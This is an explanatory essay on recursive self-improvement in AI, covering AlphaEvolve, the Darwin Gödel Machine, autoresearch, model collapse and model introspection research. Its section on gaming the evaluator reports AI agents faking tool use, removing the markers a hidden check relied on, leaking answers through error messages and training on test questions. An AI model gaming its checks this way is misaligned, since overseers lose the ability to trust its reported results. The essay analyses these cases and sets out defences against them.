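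Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, as Chalmers argued, but this is weak evidence that trial and selection can do so with a feasible amount of computing. In a 2020 report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10<sup>41</sup> calculations in total. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used less than 10<sup>27</sup>, so repeating evolution would take at least 100 trillion times as much computing. Developers should be able to do much better, because evolution was not selecting for intelligence in particular, but nobody knows how much better. We also can't tell from our own case how often evolution produces intelligence like ours, because we could only have arisen on a planet where it did.

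Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, is far cheaper because its changes are not random. It changes each weight w by a small amount according to the rule

w<sub>new</sub> = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the network's error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error rises as the weight w increases, and η sets the size of the step. If increasing a weight would make the error larger, the procedure reduces the weight slightly, and if it would make the error smaller, the procedure increases the weight slightly. Measuring ∂L/∂w for a billion weights by changing one at a time would take a billion runs of the network. A method called backpropagation calculates it for every weight at once, using about as much computation as a few runs.

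The slope of the error shows which way to move a weight but not what the weight does in the network. Developers therefore do not need to know how a model works internally to train it to write working programs. They still choose the network's design, the data and the error to reduce. Gradient descent can find weights that predict text well, but someone first had to suspect that training a network to predict text would be useful.

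Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to write down, so developers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

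If Sutton is right, Allen and Greaves were asking for something that has often been a distraction. However, his examples all come from fields with a clear measure of success, such as who won the game or which word the speaker said. People also invented the general methods, so a sceptic can agree that search and learning beat hand-coded knowledge and still ask how an AI would find the next general method. One answer is to apply trial and selection to the programs that carry out the search and learning.

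### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Gradient descent cannot edit code directly, because a line of code usually can't be made slightly different in the way that a number can. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models propose the edits instead. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program, which may be crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores.
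2. The system picks an earlier program from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other past attempts and their scores.
3. The model proposes an edit, usually as a block of code to replace an existing block. A fast model supplies most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system applies the edit and tests the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
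5. It stores promising programs with their scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it balances a program's score against features such as length and complexity. A mediocre program of an unusual kind may be one edit away from an excellent one, and a system that always edited its current best program would never make that edit.

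AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve was asked to improve a program that searches for such methods, and after 15 successive edits the program found the new one. Nobody had to know in advance why the edits would help. The evaluator counted the multiplications in each candidate method and rounded its entries so that only exact methods could pass.

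Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing, with results that Novikov and colleagues report:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulation of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| How a large multiplication in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, is split into pieces | Running time on real chips | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
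| Code for the attention step of a transformer | Running time, with outputs compared with the original's | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Area and power use, with checks that it still works | Unnecessary bits removed |

The second result is a small case of an AI speeding up its own training, since Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits. If making one part of training 23% faster saves 1% of the total time, that part took up only about 5% of the total, so by Amdahl's law no speedup of that part could save more than about 5%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

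Use of AlphaEvolve has grown since then. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year after the launch, the company says it regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips. It also says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

All four changes in the table make a computation more efficient without changing its purpose, so the evaluators could be strict. A new version of the attention code, for example, must give the same outputs as the old one, only faster. The gains are like those of Yampolskiy's compiler, though AlphaEvolve draws on a language model's knowledge of programming instead of a fixed list of optimisations. Training a network 1% faster does not make it more intelligent. In an example closer to what an intelligence explosion requires, Google DeepMind's update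 reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model's quality. The update does not state how much the quality improved or how it was measured.

AlphaEvolve also needs far fewer trials than evolution did. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and millions of proposals. With more capable models and more information in the prompt, AlphaEvolve needs thousands. In tests on the matrix problem, Novikov and colleagues found that it did worse when they used only a small model, when they left out background information, and when they made it start from the same program every time instead of building on earlier successes. Its results therefore depend partly on selection, but also depend much on the quality of the proposals, which are good because the model has learned a lot about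 programming and mathematics. EURISKO's edits were much closer to random, at least until Lenat reorganised its code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs that people give it. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to its own scaffold. It tests its changes, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove them useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a change that looks sure to help can fail. For example, a new tool that suits one model can confuse another.

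The researchers began with a deliberately simple agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the resulting agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive. New agents first attempted 10 programming tasks, and the better ones went on to 60 and then 200.

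After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself a tool for replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file. It had also begun to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

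The weights of the language models never changed. The researchers also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so the machine could not edit its own search procedure. They then tested whether the evolved scaffold would help models other than the one used in the search. These are the SWE-bench results:

| Model running the agent | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
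| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most, which suggests that the poor original scaffold had been limiting a more capable model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored well on Polyglot, at 28.9%. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, which could be partly chance on a test of a few hundred tasks.

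Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and the improved agents made none. Its scores rose at first, then levelled off well below those of the full system. This is evidence that the process was recursive and showed what Sunehag calls recursive gain, because the better agents seem to have been better at producing further improvements. In another version, without an archive, each new agent had to build on the latest one, so a single bad change could spoil everything that followed. The line that led to the full system's best agent included two temporary drops in score.

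The agent's starting score was very low, though. In late 2024, Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench for the same model with a simple scaffold written by its engineers, which also replaced specific pieces of text. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score comes from a subset of the tasks, but two weeks of search brought the agent to roughly the level that competent engineers had already reached. Zhang and colleagues say it was comparable to the best open-source agents that they could verify but behind the best commercial ones, and they leave open whether a longer run would have caught up.

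Their argument also assumes that an agent that is better at coding tests is better at improving itself. This is plausible when self-improvement consists of editing code, but an agent can be good at one and not the other. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures an agent's promise across the whole branch of agents descended from it, so an agent with a modest score may be worth keeping if its descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, the later system that can also change how it proposes changes, improved in several domains.

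Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop the agent from faking tool use. When its input became very long, Claude sometimes wrote out what looked like a test run and its results without having run any tests. The researchers had the software add special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 for avoiding this, and hid the checking code. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached a perfect 2.0 by cheating. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the system removed the markers that the check relied on. This disabled the test and gave the agent a score it hadn't earned, much as EURISKO's H59 had gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

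### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied the same method to training code. His program, autoresearch, gives a coding agent one file that trains a small language model. The agent changes the file, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The program keeps the change if the score improves and reverses it otherwise. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a critical overview of the field, 20 of about 700 changes survived. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by 11%, and they also worked on a network with twice as many layers.

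This is closer to successor building than the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, because the changes affect how a network learns. It is also quick, since 700 five-minute runs take about 58 hours. The test on the deeper network is important because it helps distinguish real improvements from chance results. If random variation made one useless change in 35 look like an improvement, 700 useless changes would also have produced about 20 apparent improvements. Such changes would be unlikely to help again on a different network. Five-minute runs could also reject changes that help only in longer training, a problem that the researchers Forethought interviewed had noticed with small experiments.

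Most of the information needed to specify the 20 successful changes must have come from the agent, which had learned from papers and code written by people. By a rough calculation, deciding which 20 of 700 changes to keep takes about 130 bits of information, as much as 16 typed characters. The exact scores carry somewhat more, but still far too little to specify 20 working changes to a training program. The process used no theory of cognition and no mechanistic knowledge, but it used a great deal of engineering knowledge.

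Richer feedback can also reduce the number of trials. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes GEPA, a method for improving the instructions given to a model. After each trial, a model writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong, which gives the method more to work with than a score. GEPA matched a reinforcement-learning method with up to 35 times fewer trials. The diagnosis can be useful even if it is wrong about how the model thinks, as long as it makes the next proposal better than a guess.

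### Knowing what to measure

Selection reduces the need to know which change will work, but someone must still be able to recognise when one has. This helps because checking a result can be easier than finding it. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors, even if finding them would take years. Likewise, a developer doesn't need a theory of cognition to see that one model solves more problems than another.

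Writing a good evaluator can still be hard. Google DeepMind says in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it could set up most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematical experts work with the system, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The difference probably lies in the problems. If the aim is to fit as many spheres as possible around another sphere, the score is the number of spheres. If an expert has only an informal idea of what makes a solution interesting, a program can score well without producing an interesting solution, and the expert may learn what to measure only by seeing such failures. Even in Google DeepMind's experiments, outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the problems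 and advised on how to state them.

Some evaluators are much more reliable than others. The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks them from formal verifiers, such as software that checks every step of a proof, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. The systems with the largest demonstrated self-improvement tended to use evaluators near the top. For models judging their own work, the survey cites an influential finding that language models mostly cannot correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation, models that revised their own drafts improved the style more than the accuracy. A model can often judge whether a sentence reads well, but if it misunderstood the original text when translating, it may misunderstand it again when revising.

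*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a similar contrast on PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve a language model by further training. The best run averaged 23% of the human baseline, but the agents beat human experts on the one task with a perfectly clear measure of success.

Sceptics can therefore restate their objection to say that an AI must be able to tell when intelligence has increased, even if it may not need to know how intelligence works. This requires less than a theory of cognition, and people have done it for many particular abilities. It may be hard to do for the broad ability to do AI research, which cannot be checked as quickly as a proof.

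### Training on self-generated data

In a 2026 paper on the limits of self-improvement in language models, the computer scientist Hector Zenil analyses mathematically what happens without an outside evaluator. He considers a series of models, each trained partly on real-world text and partly on text that earlier models wrote. He argues that if the share of real-world text shrinks towards zero, the models must degenerate. They lose variety, and their picture of the world drifts from the truth because nothing corrects it.

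The loss of variety comes from sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original data uses a rare construction, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. The chance that none of them contains the construction is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If none does, a successor that only reproduces the frequencies in its data will never use the construction, and neither will any later model. A similar process in biology is genetic drift, in which rare genes disappear from a small population by chance. Self-training of this kind involves copying and errors but no selection, so there is no reason to expect it to improve the models.

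Experiments have found this effect, known as model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation of the model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers have no reason to throw away the original data. In a simple statistical model, they showed that if each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If the new data are added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's. The real data's share of the total still shrinks towards zero then, so a shrinking share does not always cause collapse.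 But keeping the old data only stops the models from getting much worse, and is not a way to improve them.

Selection can improve a system without anyone understanding how it works. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, a proof checker accepts 100 of them, and developers train the next model on those 100. The model wrote all of the new data, but the data are better than its usual output because the checker removed the mistakes. The next model may then prove more theorems and supply harder examples for the one after. Self-play works on the same principle. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier systems became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against themselves. The only outside information these systems needed was the rules of the game, which determined who had won.

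Zenil's result is therefore a good argument against self-improvement in which a model learns only from its own unchecked output. It does not apply to AlphaEvolve or autoresearch, whose evaluators run each program and measure what happens. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI systems may overcome a shortage of good training data by learning from their own actions in simulations and in the real world. Zenil also argues that imperfect checks lead to a similar decline. This seems right if successive models keep learning from the same evaluator mistakes, but the severity depends on the size of the mistakes and whether anyone corrects them.

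### Gaming the evaluator

Selection favours whatever raises the score, including exploits the designers never intended. More trials increase the chance of finding one. If one proposal in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a search of 100 proposals has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while a search of 10,000 is almost certain to. If the exploit scores higher than any legitimate solution, the search will then build on it.

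Capable models can also look for flaws deliberately. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems are tested on building other agents. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent in this test that wrote a program designed to fail so that the error messages would reveal the correct answers, which the agent then submitted. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded an already trained model. The overview reports that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from finding unintended ways to earn a high reward.

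To guard against cheating, designers can keep the evaluator where the system can't change it, as Lenat did when he protected part of EURISKO's code. They can hide the details of the check. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when the details were not hidden. They can also test the final system on new tasks. Google tested its data-centre rule on recent workloads not used in the search, then confirmed the gain in operation. If the evaluator can check everything that matters, as with an exact multiplication method, the system may have no way to cheat.

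These defences work best when people know what a correct result looks like. The agent that removed the markers could not see the checking code, but it could edit the part of its own program that the check relied on. The researchers caught the removal because they knew what the markers were for. If an AI designs a successor with abilities that nobody has, people may not know which results are suspicious. They could have another AI write and check the tests, but they would then need a reason to trust that AI's judgement.

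Researchers disagree about how soon this problem can be solved. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a *Der Spiegel* article by Schlak (2026), Zitong Yang calls verification "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems. Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, says that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that a system that can't tell good results from bad might stop after its first round. Jeff Clune, who helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, thinks that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a financial interest in the question, since he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

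The most direct test of whether a new AI is better at AI research would be to have it build a successor and then measure the successor. Karpathy's 700 trials took a few days because each one trained a small model for five minutes. With training runs of three months, 700 trials would take 175 years one after another, or 700 times the computing power of a single run if they all ran at once. Developers can avoid most of that time and computing by using small models, coding tests and other substitutes, but they need to know which substitutes predict success in the full-sized system. A theory of cognition would help them choose. Without one, they have to learn from experience which substitutes to trust, and every check against a full-sized system requires another long trial.

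## How far a neural network can know and edit its own workings

Finding out whether a change to an AI was an improvement can take a long training run. An AI that understood its own weights might avoid many of these runs. It could work out why it fails at some task, correct the part responsible and test the result the same day. Its developers could easily give it a file of all its weights, but having the file would not be enough for it to know what to correct.

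### Weights without labels

A programmer who opens a chess program finds functions with names like "king_safety" and perhaps some comments, but a file of weights contains grids of numbers. One entry might be 0.0173, in row 512 and column 3,077 of a grid in the fortieth layer, and nothing in the file explains what that number does. Its row and column are uninformative too, because the neurons in a layer (small units that combine incoming numbers into an outgoing one) can be reordered along with their connections without changing the network's answers. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> possible orderings, and chance determines which one training produces.

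A chess program keeps its method of searching for moves separate from its library of openings, so a programmer can improve one without changing the other. In a language model, the weights hold both the procedure for adding numbers and the name of France's capital. A single neuron is often used for several unrelated tasks, so an edit meant to improve the model's arithmetic could make it worse at French.

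The number of weights is a smaller problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that a model has far too many weights to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If each weight takes three tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), a window of a million tokens holds about 330,000 weights, and a model with 100 billion weights would need about 300,000 windows. But a model that can run code would not have to read its weights. It could write a program that sets 1,000 of them to zero, run the altered network and see which abilities suffer. Researchers gain mechanistic knowledge through experiments like this, and a model would have to do them too.

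### The deep-learning objection to seed AI

In a 2023 forum discussion, a sceptic argued that Yudkowsky's scenario does not apply to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Training selects weights only by their results, so nothing ensures that the network divides into neat parts like those of a seed AI. Even good tools for studying the network may not make it as easy to modify as well-written software. An AI could still help to train a better successor, but each round would require another training run. The sceptic concluded that anyone who had expected self-editing to cause an intelligence explosion within days or weeks should now be much less confident.

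Another participant thought it would be difficult for an AI to preserve its goals, because it would have to check each edit for side effects. If no separate part of the network stored the goals, this check could be nearly as complicated as the weights themselves.

One reply to this argument was that a neural network's source code is the code that trains it and collects its data, and that the weights are only the compiled version. The sceptic answered that improving this code would not help much. This looks too pessimistic, given that the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold.

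The comparison with compiled code is imperfect, because a compiled program does what its source code specifies, whereas most of what a network's weights contain comes from training data. The reply therefore supports the idea that an AI could build a successor, but editing its own weights directly remains as hard as before.

Other participants thought that AIs might learn to predict what an edit will do, as they learned to predict how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 known protein structures and predicts new ones without providing a theory of folding. Examples of edits would be easier to collect, since a computer can change some weights, run the network and record the result millions of times. With a good enough predictor, an AI could add a missing skill to a network directly.

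Critics of this idea answered that gradient descent already calculates a useful direction for every weight, and that no predictor could provide as much information without doing an equivalent calculation. Ordinary training might also remain the more efficient way to add a skill. That seems right for small changes. But gradient descent moves in small steps from the network's current weights, so a predictor would be most valuable if it could find large changes that small steps would never reach. It is not yet known whether a predictor could do this.

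*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, explains why Yudkowsky once considered seed AI likely. In 2003 no approach to AI worked very well, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it could write a small, clean AI and leave it to improve itself. Instead, people found brute-force methods that produced a lot of intelligence but little understanding of it. Soares therefore thinks the first general AI may have such a messy mind that it masters nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it can "crack" itself. He still finds it plausible that such an AI could get a big boost early on by studying its own architecture.

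It is hard to say whether an AI would first develop nanotechnology or learn to improve itself. Physicists already have the equations that govern atoms, which gives nanotechnology one advantage over the study of minds. But an AI studying its own network could measure every part exactly, repeat any experiment and work on thousands of copies at once, which few sciences allow. Soares is surely right that an AI could have one ability without the other; it could surpass people in most of science and still not know how to improve itself.

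### Von Neumann's threshold and Kleene's theorem

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang try to state mathematically what a self-improving system must know about itself. They start from a question the mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s. Factories make things simpler than themselves, yet organisms have descendants as complex as themselves, and sometimes more complex. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equally complex or more complex ones.

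He designed an imaginary machine above this level. It floats among a large supply of spare parts and has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. It reproduces as follows:

1. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint without interpreting it.
2. The controller has the constructor follow one copy of the blueprint and build a new constructor, copier and controller.
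3. The controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

The machine follows the blueprint as instructions and also copies it, so the blueprint does not have to include a picture of itself, which would have to include a further picture, and so on. If the machine has a component beyond its three basic parts and a random error alters that component's description in the blueprint, the offspring will have the altered component and pass it on. Errors in the description of the basic parts usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

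Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that recursive self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system passes when it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes to itself. They call this capacity introspection, a technical term that here doesn't refer to feelings.

The mathematics comes from the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let f be any computable procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another, and let φ<sub>e</sub> stand for what program e does when it runs. The theorem guarantees that for some program e,

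φ<sub>e</sub> ≃ φ<sub>f(e)</sub>

which means that e behaves exactly like the program that f makes out of e. In practice, a programmer can write any program as if it already had a copy of its own text. Suppose f<sub>T</sub> simulates a program for at most T steps, V scores the simulation, and M uses the score to rewrite the program. By Kleene's theorem there is a program that simulates, scores and rewrites itself. The rewritten version can do the same, and so can the one after it.

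According to the paper's completeness theorem, such a program can turn into any other program in a finite number of rewrites. It can rewrite any of its code, including the evaluator and any safety rules, so the paper recommends keeping safeguards where the program cannot write. The proof relies on exhaustive search, using an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries all possible texts, shortest first, until it reaches the right one. For a target of only 1,000 bits, this could take around 10<sup>301</sup> steps. The theorem shows that a self-rewriting program can become a better one, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which programs are better.

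A second theorem concerns a finite system that gets no copy of its own code from outside and can work out and carry out any edit to any part of itself while leaving the rest alone. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that such a system must have enough information to reproduce itself, because one possible edit is to change nothing, and carrying that out requires the system to output its complete code. The system cannot contain a full literal copy of itself, because a part is always shorter than the whole. It therefore needs a compact description of itself and some machinery to expand it, like von Neumann's machine.

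This proof assumes that every edit involves writing out the whole successor, but a program can overwrite one cell of its memory without reproducing the others. The theorem therefore covers systems that make complete new versions of themselves, but it is less convincing for systems that edit themselves in place.

The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program meets a given standard of performance. Any evaluator will therefore misjudge some changes or fail to reach a verdict on them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem by testing programs, much as engineers do, and judging each one only on what it does within T steps.

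They note that Kleene's theorem shows that self-simulating programs exist, but not whether any language model is one. They call their view that current models fall below the threshold "an architectural assessment". They point out that an agent can rewrite its scaffold but not the model inside it, and that no deployed model has been shown to have both access to its own weights and control over them. They add that a single pass through a transformer has a limited number of steps, so the network cannot simulate itself to unlimited depth.

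A computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits and can copy it perfectly, as it does whenever someone downloads a model. So it seems mistaken to argue that a network can only describe itself approximately because its weights are numerical rather than symbolic, and that the errors will build up over repeated rewrites. A developer could also easily give an agent access to its own weights by putting them where it can read and change them, and could give it enough computing power to run a second copy.

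### A program that prints its own text

Suppose a developer did this. The following Python program, only 41 characters long, shows how much knowledge could still be missing:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template of the program. The last instruction prints the template with a copy of the template inserted, which reproduces the program's text exactly. Programmers call such a program a quine. Like von Neumann's machine, it has a blueprint of itself and the means to use it. But it contains no information about what "faster" means or which character to change to make the program faster.

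The paper's self-improving program does more than a quine, because it also simulates and scores itself. But a simulation only reveals what the program does, which anyone could discover by running it. Whether the program improves depends on the quality of the changes M proposes, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang do not specify how M works. It could make random mutations, learn from rewards or search for proofs. They show that with a proof searcher as M and a proof checker as V, their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, so it needs the same axioms. Their theorems are about access to one's own code, so they do not answer the sceptics' objection that even a system with full access would not know what to change.

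An AI needs almost no description of itself to build a successor. It can write new training code, choose the data and start a training run without reproducing its own weights, because the new network gets its weights from the run. The training code and data act as von Neumann's blueprint. An AI can edit this blueprint while knowing very little about how the finished network works inside, but it still has to know, or find out by testing, which edits help.

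Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention a similar way around the limit. If the environment gives a system its own code, as when an operator feeds a model its weights, the system does not need an internal self-description. They reply that such a system is not autonomous, because it depends on outside support. That is a fair use of the word, but an intelligence explosion does not require this sort of autonomy, because a company's servers would supply the training code to every AI researcher it runs.

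Their conjecture also only partly fits existing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its scaffold over 80 rounds without any description of its model's weights. It relied on an outside test, so it was not autonomous in their sense either, but its later agents were still better at making improvements.

### What language models can report about themselves

A model would have less need to study its weights if it could notice how it thinks. Language models talk fluently about their own thinking, but they were trained on a great deal of text in which people describe theirs, and they may be repeating what people say. Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers found an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it instead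 described the method taught in school, of carrying the one.

To distinguish a model's real self-knowledge from invention, a researcher has to know what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by adding a known pattern to the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works). To get a pattern for a word, he recorded Claude's activations when he asked it to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified it correctly. If the model had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own output.

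Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials using 50 words, at the best layer and injection strength. None of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not fully explain the result. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that other details in its successful reports, such as how the thought felt, may be invented.

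In another experiment he inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer, where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as its own. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, which is a form of self-monitoring, but an outsider can fool this check by altering that state.

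Later experiments found similar abilities in openly available models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. It almost always denied that an injection had taken place, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of one. The model detected far more injections when given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma3-27B detected injections better when the researchers removed a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests.

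| Model and condition | Detected injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | – | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen-32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | – | – |
| Qwen-32B, after reading the document | 39.9% | – | 0.6 points higher |
| Gemma3-27B, as released | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The set-ups differ too much to rank the models. Even in the better results, the models fail to notice a lot. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, and the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which one it was. If all nine were equally likely, a perfect answer would carry about 3.2 bits.

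*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also explains part of how Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. Some components respond to unusual activity and suppress others that produce the answer "no" by default. Different components then identify the concept. Models that have only learned to predict text lack this ability, which appears when developers train them to prefer some answers over others. The researchers found this by measuring and altering the network from outside, not from the model's reports.

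Researchers still disagree about whether a model has any special access to itself in more natural conditions. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. They also cite Song and colleagues, who compared 21 models and found that a model predicted its own judgements of grammar no better than a similar model could predict them.

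### The reportable part of a network

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activity that it can put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub>/∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the network's state in that layer and h<sub>final</sub> is its state in the last layer, at the same or a later point in the text. The derivative measures how much a small change in h<sub>ℓ</sub> shifts h<sub>final</sub>. It was averaged over 1,000 texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it leads to in one text. Multiplying the current state by J<sub>ℓ</sub> gives a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, and the words with the highest scores show what the model is ready to talk about.

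Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears inside the model, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so it had evidently been using the "spider" pattern to reason.

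This reportable part holds only a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the network's activity. Without it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when they asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote good Spanish.

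In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an invited commentary, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also describe what the study found as a reportable part of the activity in the model's intermediate layers. The study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is informed criticism rather than a replication. Gurnee and colleagues say their method is approximate and misses many concepts that take more than one token to write.

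The Spanish test is discouraging for self-editing. The model could report which language it had in mind, but its skill at writing that language did not depend on the part it could report. People can likewise report that they thought of a spider, but not how their neurons retrieved the fact that it has eight legs. Better introspection of this kind could help a model notice what it was thinking when it made a mistake, but it would not reveal which weights to change.

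### From studying a network to editing it

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, could supply the mechanistic knowledge that introspection does not. So far it has contributed much less to AI's abilities than larger training runs have, but it has helped people design at least one new network. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues studied why a rival type of network did worse than transformers at language, using tests modelled on the induction head, the transformer component that finds an earlier occurrence of a word. They found that the rival was bad at recalling earlier words and comparing them, and designed a new layer to do both. A network that combined this layer with two ordinary transformer layers predicted text slightly better than a comparable transformer.

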